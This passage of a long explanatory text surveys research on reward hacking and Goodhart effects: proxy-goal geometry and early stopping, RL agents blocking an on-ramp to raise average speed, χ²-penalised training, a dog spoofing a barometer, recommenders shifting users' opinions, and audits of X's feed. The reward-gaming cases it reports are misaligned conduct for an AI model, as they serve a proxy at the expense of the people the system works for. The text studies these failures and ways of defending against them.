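If the wall leaned to the right, the goal would have kept rising. In general, the goal can start to fall at a face only if the angle between the proxy and the goal is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to that face. Here those angles are 60 and 30 degrees. If the goal were only 20 degrees from the proxy, moving along the same wall would still raise the goal by 0.17 per unit moved.

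The path then meets further faces, and each new stretch adds less to the proxy per unit of movement than the one before, or at best the same. The later stretches therefore run closer to a right angle with the proxy's direction, where the goal is more likely to fall. The last gains in the proxy are thus the smallest and the most likely to harm the goal, as in Neth's example, where gaining the last quarter of a unit of happiness meant losing two units of beauty.

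Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in four kinds of small artificial environment: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff that the agent can slip off, environments with random transitions between up to 512 states, and branching trees. In each environment they drew a random goal and an unrelated random reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then trained agents on each proxy with increasing optimisation pressure. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the score on the goal ended below its peak.

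That share depends on the mix of proxies, which ranged from the goal itself to a reward unrelated to it. It also counts any fall from the peak, so it does not measure how often the agent ended up worse than it began. Since these agents began by acting at random, the starting point was usually easy to beat. The experiments do show that a limit on what policies can achieve is enough to produce the pattern, even without cheating, a faulty sensor or other people.

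### Stopping before the fall

The same geometry gives a rule for stopping early. Suppose the principal is confident that the angle between proxy and goal is at most θ. The agent should stop when the next stretch of training adds less to the proxy, per unit of movement in the polytope, than

sin θ × the length of the proxy's arrow

In the two-dimensional example the arrow has length 1. If θ is 60 degrees, the threshold is 0.87. The agent gains 1 per unit on the way to the wall and only 0.5 along it, so it stops at the wall, where the goal is at its peak. If θ is 20 degrees, the threshold is 0.34 and the agent continues along the wall, which is right because every goal within 20 degrees of the proxy is still rising.

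The rule prevented the fall in every one of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but on average it gave up about 10 percent of the true reward in the random environments, 20 percent in the trees, 30 percent in the ordinary grids and more than 40 percent in the grids with a cliff. The losses varied a lot, and in the random environments the median was only about 0.1 percent. The agent loses reward because it stops as soon as any goal within the angle θ would fall, even if nearly all the others would go on rising.

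The principal also has to know θ, which depends on the goal it cannot measure. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from occasional expert judgements or, if the proxy was learned, from the amount of data used to learn it. An estimate that is too high only makes the agent stop too soon, but one that is too low may leave the principal with no protection from the rule. The agent's occupancy measure can also be hard to estimate in a large environment.

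### Larger models and sudden drops

In these small environments, optimisation pressure is a single adjustable number. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) instead studied what happens when the agent itself becomes more capable. Skalse and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, it was the first peer-reviewed study specifically about reward hacking. Its neural networks were small by present standards, but researchers still use its traffic, epidemic and diabetes simulators as tests.

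Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty proxies for four environments and trained networks of different sizes on each. The largest network had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Goal as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | too small a penalty for acceleration | no fall |
| Road traffic | too small a penalty for changing lanes | sudden fall |
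| Road traffic | average speed in place of commuting time | sudden fall |
| Road traffic | speed measured only near a merge | sudden fall |
| Covid restrictions | too little weight on health | no fall |
| Covid restrictions | political cost left out | sudden fall |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | too little weight on smooth movement | no fall |
| Riverraid | a penalty for shooting added | no fall |
| Insulin for diabetes | health risk in place of cost | gradual fall |

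Five of the nine proxies became harmful as the agents got larger, four of them abruptly. Pan and colleagues call the abrupt cases phase transitions because above some size the agent switched to a different kind of behavior.

The researchers also varied three measures of capability other than network size. When they trained an agent for longer on the Riverraid proxy that underweights smooth movement, its score on the goal first rose with the proxy score and then fell, although larger networks had done no harm there. When they let cars choose their acceleration more precisely, the proxy score stayed about the same and the goal score fell. More Covid testing, which gave the agent better information about infections, had a similar but weaker effect.

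### The blocked on-ramp

In the traffic case that Pan and colleagues describe most fully, cars from an on-ramp merge onto a busy highway. The agent controls some of the cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The goal is short commutes with little acceleration. The proxy replaces commuting time with the average speed of all the cars, which sounds nearly the same.

Smaller networks learned to merge in a way that slowed the highway only slightly, while larger ones learned to stop their cars on the ramp and never merge. Average speed rose because the highway traffic, which greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp, no longer had to make room for them. Average commuting time also rose, because the passengers on the ramp never arrived.

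Some invented numbers show how one action can do both. Suppose there are twenty cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all twenty-one travel at 24 metres per second. If it stops, the other twenty travel at 28, and the average is

(20 × 28 + 0) / 21 = 26.7

The stopped car's speed can't go below zero, so it can lower the average speed by only a limited amount. But its commuting time grows for as long as it is stopped, so it can raise the average commuting time without limit.

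Faster merging and a blocked ramp both raise the proxy, average speed, but only faster merging is wanted. A blocked ramp raises it by clearing the highway, and also lengthens the commutes of the people on the ramp. The proxy was tolerable while the agent could raise it only by merging well, and became harmful once the agent could work out that not merging scored higher.

This may also explain why the drop was so sudden. The two strategies have similar scores on the proxy, 24 and 26.7 in the example, but are far apart on the goal. A slightly better agent can therefore switch from one to the other, and the principal would have seen no sign of this in the record of the smaller agents.

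Pan and colleagues tested whether software could spot the harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. For the blocked ramp they had 23 policies, seven of them harmful. In comparisons between a harmful policy and a harmless one, two of their three detectors gave the harmful policy the higher alarm score about 53 and 55 percent of the time, and the third did so 71 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. They ran five such tests on traffic and Covid policies, and each detector did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one of them.

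Whether the other cases are harmful depends more on whom the agent is meant to serve. In the Covid simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as worse because people may resent restrictions when they see few signs of illness, but a government willing to accept that resentment might be pleased. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, this cost more overall, which harms only a patient who would rather save money than lower the risk.

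### Correlation under ordinary behaviour

Most of these proxies had a strong positive correlation with the goal, so they were not simply bad proxies. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of a policy, both very early in training and when the proxy was highest, and found that it was usually lower after training. Among the cases they tested, only average speed at the merge had a negative correlation with the goal.

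In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) studied a version of the same traffic problem and found a clear positive correlation between higher average speeds and shorter commutes. They measured it moment by moment while the controlled cars drove much as people do. The correlation holds under this kind of driving because people rarely stop indefinitely on an on-ramp. Whether average speed looks like a good proxy therefore depends on how the cars are driven when the principal collects the data.

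Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of reward hacking on this. They choose a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, to represent the behaviour the designer had in mind. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the goal over the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on such a proxy does worse on the goal than the base policy, which means that status-quo loss is positive when the base policy is the status quo. Unlike Skalse and colleagues' definition, this one excludes proxies that were never plausible and falls in performance on the goal that still leave the principal better off than under the base policy.

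They then prove a limit on the damage. Let G be the agent's gain on the goal over the base policy and P its gain on the proxy, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

G ≥ (P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

The term χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the base policy. If the base policy produces a situation with frequency q and the agent with frequency p, then

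χ² = Σ p²/q − 1

where the sum runs over all situations, meaning combinations of state and action. The bound applies only if the agent never enters a situation that the base policy never produces.

If blocked ramps make up one in 10,000 moments of human driving and one in ten moments under the trained agent, χ² is about 100. If r is 0.8, the proxy then has to rise by about 6 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees that the goal has not fallen. The KL divergence, which developers of language models usually penalise, is only about 0.6, because it depends on the logarithm of p/q. The two measures differ far more in the construction by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, where a model makes extreme answers slightly more likely, giving a KL divergence of about 0.0003 and a χ² of about 100 million.

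Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train agents on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to the square root of χ². They apply the penalty to the situations the agent reaches, not just to its choice of action in each one. In the diabetes simulation, this matters because an agent that gives slightly less insulin each time acts almost like the base policy, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range.

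They compared the methods in five environments. In their diabetes simulation, the goal is the patient's health and the proxy prioritizes cheap insulin, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' version. In the tomato garden, the goal is for a robot to water plants, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants look watered. For the chatbot, a small reward model serves as the proxy and a larger one stands in for the goal. The table gives the median value of the goal, and higher is better.

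| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations | Trained on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Covid | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

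Without a penalty, every agent did worse than its base policy, although every proxy correlated positively with the goal. These results are weak evidence of how common such harm is, since the researchers chose environments already known for it. With the χ² penalty, the agent did better than its base policy in all five cases. In the diabetes simulation it achieved about 86 percent of the improvement that training on the goal itself gave, but in the Covid simulation only about 11 percent. The penalty keeps the agent close to its base policy, which protects the principal better than it helps the agent find good policies unlike the base.

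These results also use the best penalty strength for each case, which Laidlaw and colleagues could pick because they could measure the goal. In practice, a principal would have to set the strength from an estimate of r.

### Training against the worst plausible goal

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but treat the goal as unknown. They consider every possible goal that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible on whichever of these would be worst for it. For a given policy, they show that the gain on this worst goal is

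rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

This is the exact minimum, so it is never below Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. If r is 0.8, P is 3 and χ² is 16, the older bound guarantees a gain of 0.75 standard deviations and the new formula 0.81. Both become positive when P exceeds √((1 − r²) × χ²), so they identify the same policies as certain to help. The new formula measures the guaranteed benefit of those policies more accurately, so training with it can lead to a different policy.

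The condition is harder to meet when the correlation is weak. P can never exceed the square root of χ², and the agent is certain to help if its proxy gain is at least 44 percent of that maximum when r is 0.9, or at least 95 percent when r is 0.3. Liu and colleagues used 0.9 for the diabetes simulation, 0.7 for Covid, 0.4 for the tomato garden and the chatbot, and 0.3 for traffic. In each case they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r yet.

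Liu and colleagues trained agents with each method five times per environment. Their agents did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' on the worst-case goal and were competitive on the actual goal. The worst-case result is partly expected, since the new method trains for the quantity that the test measures. For a more independent check, they used the traffic and Covid simulations. For each of several values of the correlation r, they drew 1,000 sets of weights for the features that make up the goal and scored the trained agents on all of them. Across a wide range of correlations, the new method's scores were higher on average and varied less.

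Some of the improvement comes simply from better training of a separate neural network that both methods use to estimate how much more often the agent enters each situation than the base policy does. Liu and colleagues found that the older method had trained this network too little, so its agents still entered situations that the base policy rarely or never produced. Training that network more, with no other change, improved the older method's worst-case results. Good estimates may be hard to get, though. Liu and colleagues' upper limit on the error shrinks at best with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving that limit takes at least sixteen times as much data.

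They also tried a version that assumes the goal is a weighted sum of known features. It did best when the test used the features available in training, and worse when the goal contained others. In the Covid simulation, for example, the proxy leaves out political cost, which counts as much as infections in the goal. A method that relies on a complete list of features will give less protection to a principal who has forgotten one like this.

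### The dog and the barometer

All these agents were right about what raised their reward, but the reward was flawed. An agent can also mistake a correlate of its reward for a cause, even if the reward is exactly what the principal wants. Ashton shows this in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* with a simulated dog that wants a walk in Scotland.

High air pressure usually brings sunshine and low pressure usually brings rain. The dog cannot observe the pressure, but it can see a barometer that is right 90 percent of the time. It can go out with or without a coat, wait, or press a button that sets the barometer to high. Waiting and pressing the button each take one step and give a reward of −1. Going out without a coat gives a reward of 8 in the sun and −8 in the rain. Going out with a coat gives 4 in the rain and −8 in the sun. In the main experiment the pressure at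 each step is independent of the pressure before.

In the terms of the causal diagrams, pressure is a parent of both the reading and the weather, so the reading predicts the weather until the dog sets it. Pressing the button leaves the weather alone and destroys the information. The expected rewards follow from the probabilities:

| What the dog does when the reading is low | Average reward |
|---|---|
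| Presses the button, then goes out without a coat | 2.06 |
| Goes out with a coat | 3.48 |
| Waits for a high reading, then goes out without a coat | 4.12 |

Ashton trained the dog ten times with each of two standard learning methods, DQN and A2C. The dog learned to press the button in every DQN run, earning an average reward of 2.05, and to wait in every A2C run, earning an average of 4.15. In another experiment, where pressure tended to persist from one step to the next, the dog again learned to press the button in every DQN run, with an average reward of 0.87, and in none of the A2C runs, with an average of 3.58.

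Ashton's explanation is that DQN learns from a stored memory of past steps, including steps taken under other policies. That memory doesn't record whether a high reading followed a button press, so the rewards that came after genuine high readings also count in favour of going out after a false one. A2C is on-policy, so it learns only from the policy it is currently following. If that policy never presses the button, every high reading it learns from is genuine. This is a conjecture, since Ashton compared one method of each kind, on their default settings, and the two differ in other ways. He adds that giving the learner its previous actions and observations might also solve the problem.

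When Ashton let the dog see the pressure, neither method led it to press the button. Better information removed the error because pressing the button had never raised the dog's reward. Blocking the on-ramp, by contrast, did raise average speed, so a better-informed driver would have had even less reason to merge.

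## A content recommender: reading the conflict from a causal diagram before deployment

In the highway traffic simulation, researchers discovered that the proxy rewarded a blocked on-ramp only after they had trained the drivers. A principal can sometimes spot such a conflict earlier by drawing a diagram of what causes what. The usual example is a recommender, the software that picks which posts a person sees on a social media site. Its designers want it to show posts that suit each user's interests, but they reward it for clicks. Clicks depend on the posts and on the user's opinions, and posts can change opinions. A recommender can therefore earn clicks by finding posts the user already likes or by turning the user into someone who clicks more. The designers don't want it to change people's opinions to get clicks, so induced opinion change is an unwanted parent of the metric in the diagram.

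### Decisions, chances and rewards

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse this recommender with a causal influence diagram, which is a causal diagram with three kinds of node. A decision node is something the agent chooses, here the posts. A utility node is a quantity the agent tries to make as large as possible, here clicks. Everything else is a chance node. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses. The recommender's diagram has these arrows:

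- original opinions → model of the user's opinions → posts
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- posts → influenced opinions
- posts → clicks
- influenced opinions → clicks

A user's original opinions are those held before seeing the posts, and influenced opinions are those held afterwards. The recommender has access only to the company's model of the original opinions.

The arrows show which variables affect which, but we need numbers to see what the recommender would do. Suppose it chooses between a week of ordinary posts and a week of inflammatory ones. Ordinary posts leave a moderate user moderate, while inflammatory posts make the user hostile to the other political party. The table gives invented click rates.

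| Clicks per 100 posts | From a moderate user | From a hostile user |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posts | 10 | 6 |
| Inflammatory posts | 8 | 14 |

Ordinary posts bring in 10 clicks and inflammatory ones 14, so the recommender picks inflammatory posts. These suit the user's original, moderate opinions less well, since they would bring in only 8 clicks if those opinions didn't change. The other 6 clicks come from the change in the user's opinions.

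### The path test

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable is a means of getting reward. Everitt and colleagues define the incentive as present if the best policy would get a different reward when the variable had the value that some other decision would have given it, with nothing else changed. In the example, the best policy gets 14 clicks. It would get 8 if the user saw the same inflammatory posts but had the opinions that ordinary posts would have left. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions.

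Everitt and colleagues prove that we can tell from the diagram alone whether such an incentive is possible. It is possible exactly when the arrows lead from the decision, through the variable, to a utility node. The recommender's diagram contains the path

posts → influenced opinions → clicks

so it fails the test. Original opinions are different. They also affect clicks, by way of influenced opinions, but no arrow leads from posts to original opinions, so the recommender has no incentive to control them.

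One half of the proof is short. The agent can't change a variable if no path leads to it from the decision, and changing the variable doesn't affect the reward if no path leads from one to the other. In either case, the agent gains nothing by acting through that variable, whatever numbers we put in the table.

The other half guarantees much less. If there is a path, some set of numbers that fits the diagram produces an incentive, but the real numbers may not. The diagram also doesn't show the incentive's size or direction. Suppose a hostile user clicked on 9 inflammatory posts in 100 instead of 14. The recommender would then choose ordinary posts. It would still have an incentive to influence the user's opinions, but now to keep the user moderate, because its clicks would fall from 10 to 6 if the user became hostile. The diagram is the same in both cases, just as the diagram of the rat bounty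 was the same whether killing or breeding cost more.

The test can therefore rule out an incentive when the diagram has no path for it, but finding a path only gives the designers a reason to investigate. They also have to decide which paths they object to, because the path they want, posts → clicks, leads to the reward too.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues suggest changing the recommender's reward. The company first trains a separate model of the user's preferences, which predicts how likely the user would be to click on each post given their original opinions. The recommender is then rewarded for predicted clicks instead of real ones. In the new diagram, arrows lead to the reward from the posts and from the model of the user's opinions. Posts still influence the user's actual opinions, but no arrow leads from those influenced opinions to the reward, so the unwanted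 path is gone. The path posts → predicted clicks remains, so the recommender still has an incentive to show posts that the user would like.

In the example, the predictions come from the column for the moderate user. That column lists 10 for ordinary posts and 8 for inflammatory ones, so the recommender picks ordinary posts. The company gives up 4 real clicks per 100 posts.

The redesign works only if the model predicts what the original user would click on. If the company trained it on people who had already read a long run of inflammatory posts, its predictions would include the effect of those posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the site offered it on its own.

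### Path-specific objectives and side effects

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) develop this redesign into a general method. They call part of an agent's environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. Political opinions may be delicate in this sense. A company could hardly write down which opinions its users should hold, and it might be unethical to try. The method removes any reward for changing users' opinions, so the company does not have to decide what those opinions should be.

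Write clicks(a, o) for the clicks that posts a get from a user with opinions o, and o(a) for the opinions that posts a produce. An ordinary recommender maximises clicks(a, o(a)). A path-specific objective uses the opinions that the user would have had under some default choice of posts, d:

clicks(a, o(d))

This counts the effect of the posts on clicks along every path except the one through opinions. The designers can estimate o(d) by simulating a default policy they trust, by applying a rule for how opinions usually develop, or by freezing opinions at a known value, as Everitt and colleagues do in their redesign.

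Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate takes the long way, but it uses the short way if the person has ended up in the river by accident. The method therefore differs from requiring the agent to hold every omitted feature constant, which would make it keep trimming a tree to stop it from growing.

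Opinions can still change as a side effect. Suppose our moderate user clicks on 12 inflammatory posts in 100 instead of 8, perhaps out of shock. Inflammatory posts then get more clicks, 12 to 10, even with opinions held fixed. The recommender shows them and the user becomes hostile, although the recommender had no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate variable to be stable, meaning that an agent with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to damage it. They regard proving stability as an open problem. Preferences in their own recommender simulation are not stable, because people become more interested in whatever the system shows them. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it, while click predictions remained about as accurate. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift.

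The method is also hard to apply outside a simulation. When an agent acts over several steps, designers cannot determine the path-specific effect from experiments alone, so they have to make further assumptions. They must also observe the delicate variable at least partly, which is difficult when that variable is a person's opinions.

### What happened to simulated users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, used simulated users to measure how much a recommender might gain by changing preferences. Each user's preference tended to shift over time towards whatever the feed made easier to satisfy. The researchers compared a recommender trained on immediate engagement with one trained by reinforcement learning on engagement over a longer period.

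Carroll and colleagues also judged the posts that users picked by the user's original preferences and by the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. They treat the random recommender as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original preferences | Value by undisturbed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
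| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got about 31 percent more engagement than the short-sighted one by shifting users' preferences to a region where their choices were easier to predict. Judged by their original preferences, the posts they ended up choosing were worth nothing to them. The third recommender lost reward when users' choices would have had little value by the two other standards. This penalty kept users' preferences much closer to where they began, but lowered engagement by about 30 percent.

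The short-sighted recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, though much less. It had no incentive to do so, because a change in preferences affects only later clicks and its reward counted only immediate ones. Unlike a path-specific objective, a penalty on the change itself covers such side effects. But it also discourages changes that users might welcome, such as acquiring a new interest.

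Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences. They made users more predictable in some regions of preference space than in others, which gave the recommender a reason to steer users toward the more predictable regions. The experiment shows how the unwanted path can work, but doesn't estimate how strong it is among real people.

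### What engagement ranking selects on a real platform

The best evidence from real users comes from Twitter (now X), whose algorithm ranked tweets by predicting engagement such as retweets and replies. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited this algorithm over two weeks in February 2023. The study recruited 806 people in the United States, who installed a browser extension that collected the top ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed, and participants rated all the tweets in random order. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the algorithm from the effect of whom people follow.

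The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| Participants' ratings | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
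| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

For political tweets, the metric and the goal conflicted. People wanted the algorithm's choices less than they wanted the newest tweets, although Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site.

The audit is weaker evidence about lasting opinions, because participants reported how they felt straight after each tweet, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that such feelings may not persist. The result could also have occurred without the unwanted path. An algorithm that predicts engagement tweet by tweet is closer to Everitt and colleagues' redesign than to the long-term recommender in the simulation. It may have picked hostile tweets simply because people react to them, just as the shocked moderate clicks on 12 posts in 100.

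Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, give some support to that explanation. In autumn 2024 they compared the values that 715 American X users said they held, such as caring or tradition, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match the users' own values (average correlation 0.30), but the values that the algorithm was more likely to promote correlated at −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

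Some kinds of engagement were better proxies than others. People mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values. The content they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats it went slightly against their values, perhaps because they were arguing. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so irritation may be a strong unwanted parent of its engagement score. However, the figures for users' own engagement come from only 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test.

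Asking users what they want does not remove the problem either. Milli and colleagues reranked tweets for each user by how much that user said they wanted to see such tweets. The selected tweets were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because fewer came from the other side and fewer were hostile towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When they broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing those without hostility, hostile content fell sharply without increasing users' exposure to their own side.

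### Do the posts change opinions?

Testing the arrow from posts to opinions requires an experiment that changes people's feeds. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. People who switched the other way showed no significant change in their views.

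The difference may come from the accounts people follow. Those who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in a chronological feed too. This could also explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no political effect when it replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. But people had chosen their original feed, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Neither switch changed affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other.

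In *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, Beckwith reports on a test in which researchers used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X. Changing people's exposure to hostile political posts altered their feelings towards the opposing party within days.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger test over six months around the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, such as feeds that promoted constructive posts or added reliable news. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap in feelings by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. This effect is small, about 0.03 standard deviations, but the gap in the United States has widened by only about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades. Users of the alternative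 feeds also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being did not change.

Posts can therefore change opinions and feelings, though by small amounts over weeks or months. None of these experiments isolated the other arrow on the unwanted path, from changed opinions to more engagement. The algorithm in Gauthier and colleagues' study raised engagement and shifted opinions, but it also showed people more popular and entertaining posts, which alone could explain the extra engagement. Engagement ranking can favour posts that people do not want, but it is unclear whether real recommenders gain much engagement by changing what people think.

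### Three ways the diagram can mislead

Mateusz sorts errors in a causal diagram by which of three aspects is wrong. The structure is the set of variables and arrows, the functions determine how strongly and in what direction each variable depends on its parents, and the randomness is the distribution of everything the diagram leaves out. An error may exist from the start, arise because the world changes before the principal acts, or result from the principal's own action.

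Errors of structure are the most serious for the path test, because only they can make a finding of no incentive wrong. Suppose the company adopts the redesign but retrains its click model every month on recent clicks. This adds a path that the original diagram lacks:

influenced opinions → recorded clicks → next month's model → predicted clicks

A recommender that works for long-term reward could now gain by changing opinions again.

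The company's own choices can also add a path to the diagram. Platforms commonly test several versions of a ranking algorithm and keep the one that brings most users back. Even if each version is short-sighted, this process selects for anything that keeps people on the site, including a change in their opinions. A diagram of a single recommender would leave out this path. Farquhar and colleagues' simulation includes a similar contest, in which copies of the most successful recommenders regularly replace the least successful, and they applied their path-specific objective to the scores in that contest.

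Deployment can also change what people post. Milli and colleagues point out that people will produce more of the kinds of content an algorithm rewards. If it rewards angry posts, the chronological feed gets angrier too, so a company that uses that feed as a neutral baseline will underestimate its algorithm's effect.

An error about the functions leaves every arrow in place but gives an effect the wrong size or sign. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a model trained on past behaviour predicted how users would respond to new recommenders. It correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it underestimated the damage from the unpenalised one. It estimated the value of that recommender's posts, judged by users' original preferences, at 1.28, but the true value was −0.08.

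A function that is right for one platform can also be wrong for another. Stray and colleagues found that their alternative feeds reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. A company that had studied only Facebook would have concluded that less polarising feeds reduce engagement, which would have been wrong for X.

Even with the right arrows and functions, the company may misjudge how much people differ. Random variation that adds the same amount to every option is harmless, because it leaves the best option unchanged. But suppose that only a fraction q of moderate users become hostile after reading inflammatory posts, and that the rest stay moderate. With the click rates from the first table, inflammatory posts earn

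8 + 6q

clicks per 100, against 10 for ordinary posts. They win if more than a third of users are susceptible. If the company tests the recommender on volunteers of whom a fifth are susceptible, it will expect 9.2 clicks from inflammatory posts and conclude that the recommender will avoid them. If half of its real users are susceptible, inflammatory posts earn 11, and the recommender will choose them.

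Volunteers may well differ from other users in ways like this. In Milli and colleagues' audit, 53 percent of participants were under 35, compared with 33 percent of Twitter users in a national survey.

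## Loan and college applicants: telling gaming from improvement with data

People who repay loans differ from people who default in many ways, and a bank's records don't show which differences cause repayment. This matters once the bank publishes its scoring rule, because applicants then change whatever raises their score. Some of these changes make an applicant a better borrower, but early work on the problem, which computer scientists call strategic classification, treated them all as manipulation.

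### Three ways to raise one credit score

Suppose a bank gives applicants one point for each percent of their credit-card limit they haven't used. In its records, 80 percent of people who scored 20 repaid their loans, as did 88 percent of those who scored 60. One applicant owes $4,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit, so she scores 20. The table gives invented figures for her options. The bank can't see the payday loan, which is a short-term loan at very high interest.

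| What she does | Card debt | Card limit | Score | Chance that she repays the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4,000 | $5,000 | 20 | 80% |
| Spends less and pays off half the debt | $2,000 | $5,000 | 60 | 88% |
| Gets a higher limit from the card company | $4,000 | $10,000 | 60 | 80% |
| Pays off half the debt with a payday loan | $2,000 | $5,000 | 60 | 70% |

The bank sees the same score of 60 whether she improves her finances, leaves them alone or damages them. The rule's effect on repayment depends on how many applicants choose each option. If 50 of 100 such applicants spend less, 30 get a higher limit and 20 take a payday loan, the repayment rate rises from 80 to 82 percent. If the numbers are 20, 50 and 30, it falls to 78.6 percent.

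*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines the improvement from a rule as the average outcome after people respond minus the average before. It classes a rule as incentivising improvement if this difference is positive, and as incentivising gaming otherwise. "Gaming" therefore covers both a rule that wastes effort, where the difference is zero, and one that does harm, where it is negative, so a principal worried about harm has to look at the difference itself.

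A college that admits applicants by their grades rewards hard work, but Manheim points out that students can also get higher grades by taking easier classes, which may leave them less prepared. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) mentions a more serious case that Virginia Eubanks described. A child welfare risk score counted a family's past use of public services such as food stamps, and Eubanks argued that families might avoid this help for fear of being labeled high-risk.

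### When some rule can reward the right effort

Kleinberg and Raghavan ask when an evaluator can find any rule that leads people to spend their effort as the evaluator wants. They draw an effort graph, with actions on one side and measured features on the other. An arrow runs from each action to every feature it raises, and the number on the arrow is the amount that one unit of effort adds to that feature. The person being evaluated has a fixed amount of effort and spends it to get the best possible score.

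Their example is a class with a test and homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating on the test raises only the test mark, and copying answers raises only the homework mark. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one of them.

| Ten hours spent on | Test | Homework | Grade if both count equally | Grade if the test counts 80% |
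|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Cheating on the test | 30 | 0 | 15 | 24 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| Cheating and copying, five hours each | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Cheating or copying can raise a single mark faster than studying, but studying is the fastest way to raise both marks together. With these numbers, the student will study if the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade, and will otherwise cheat or copy.

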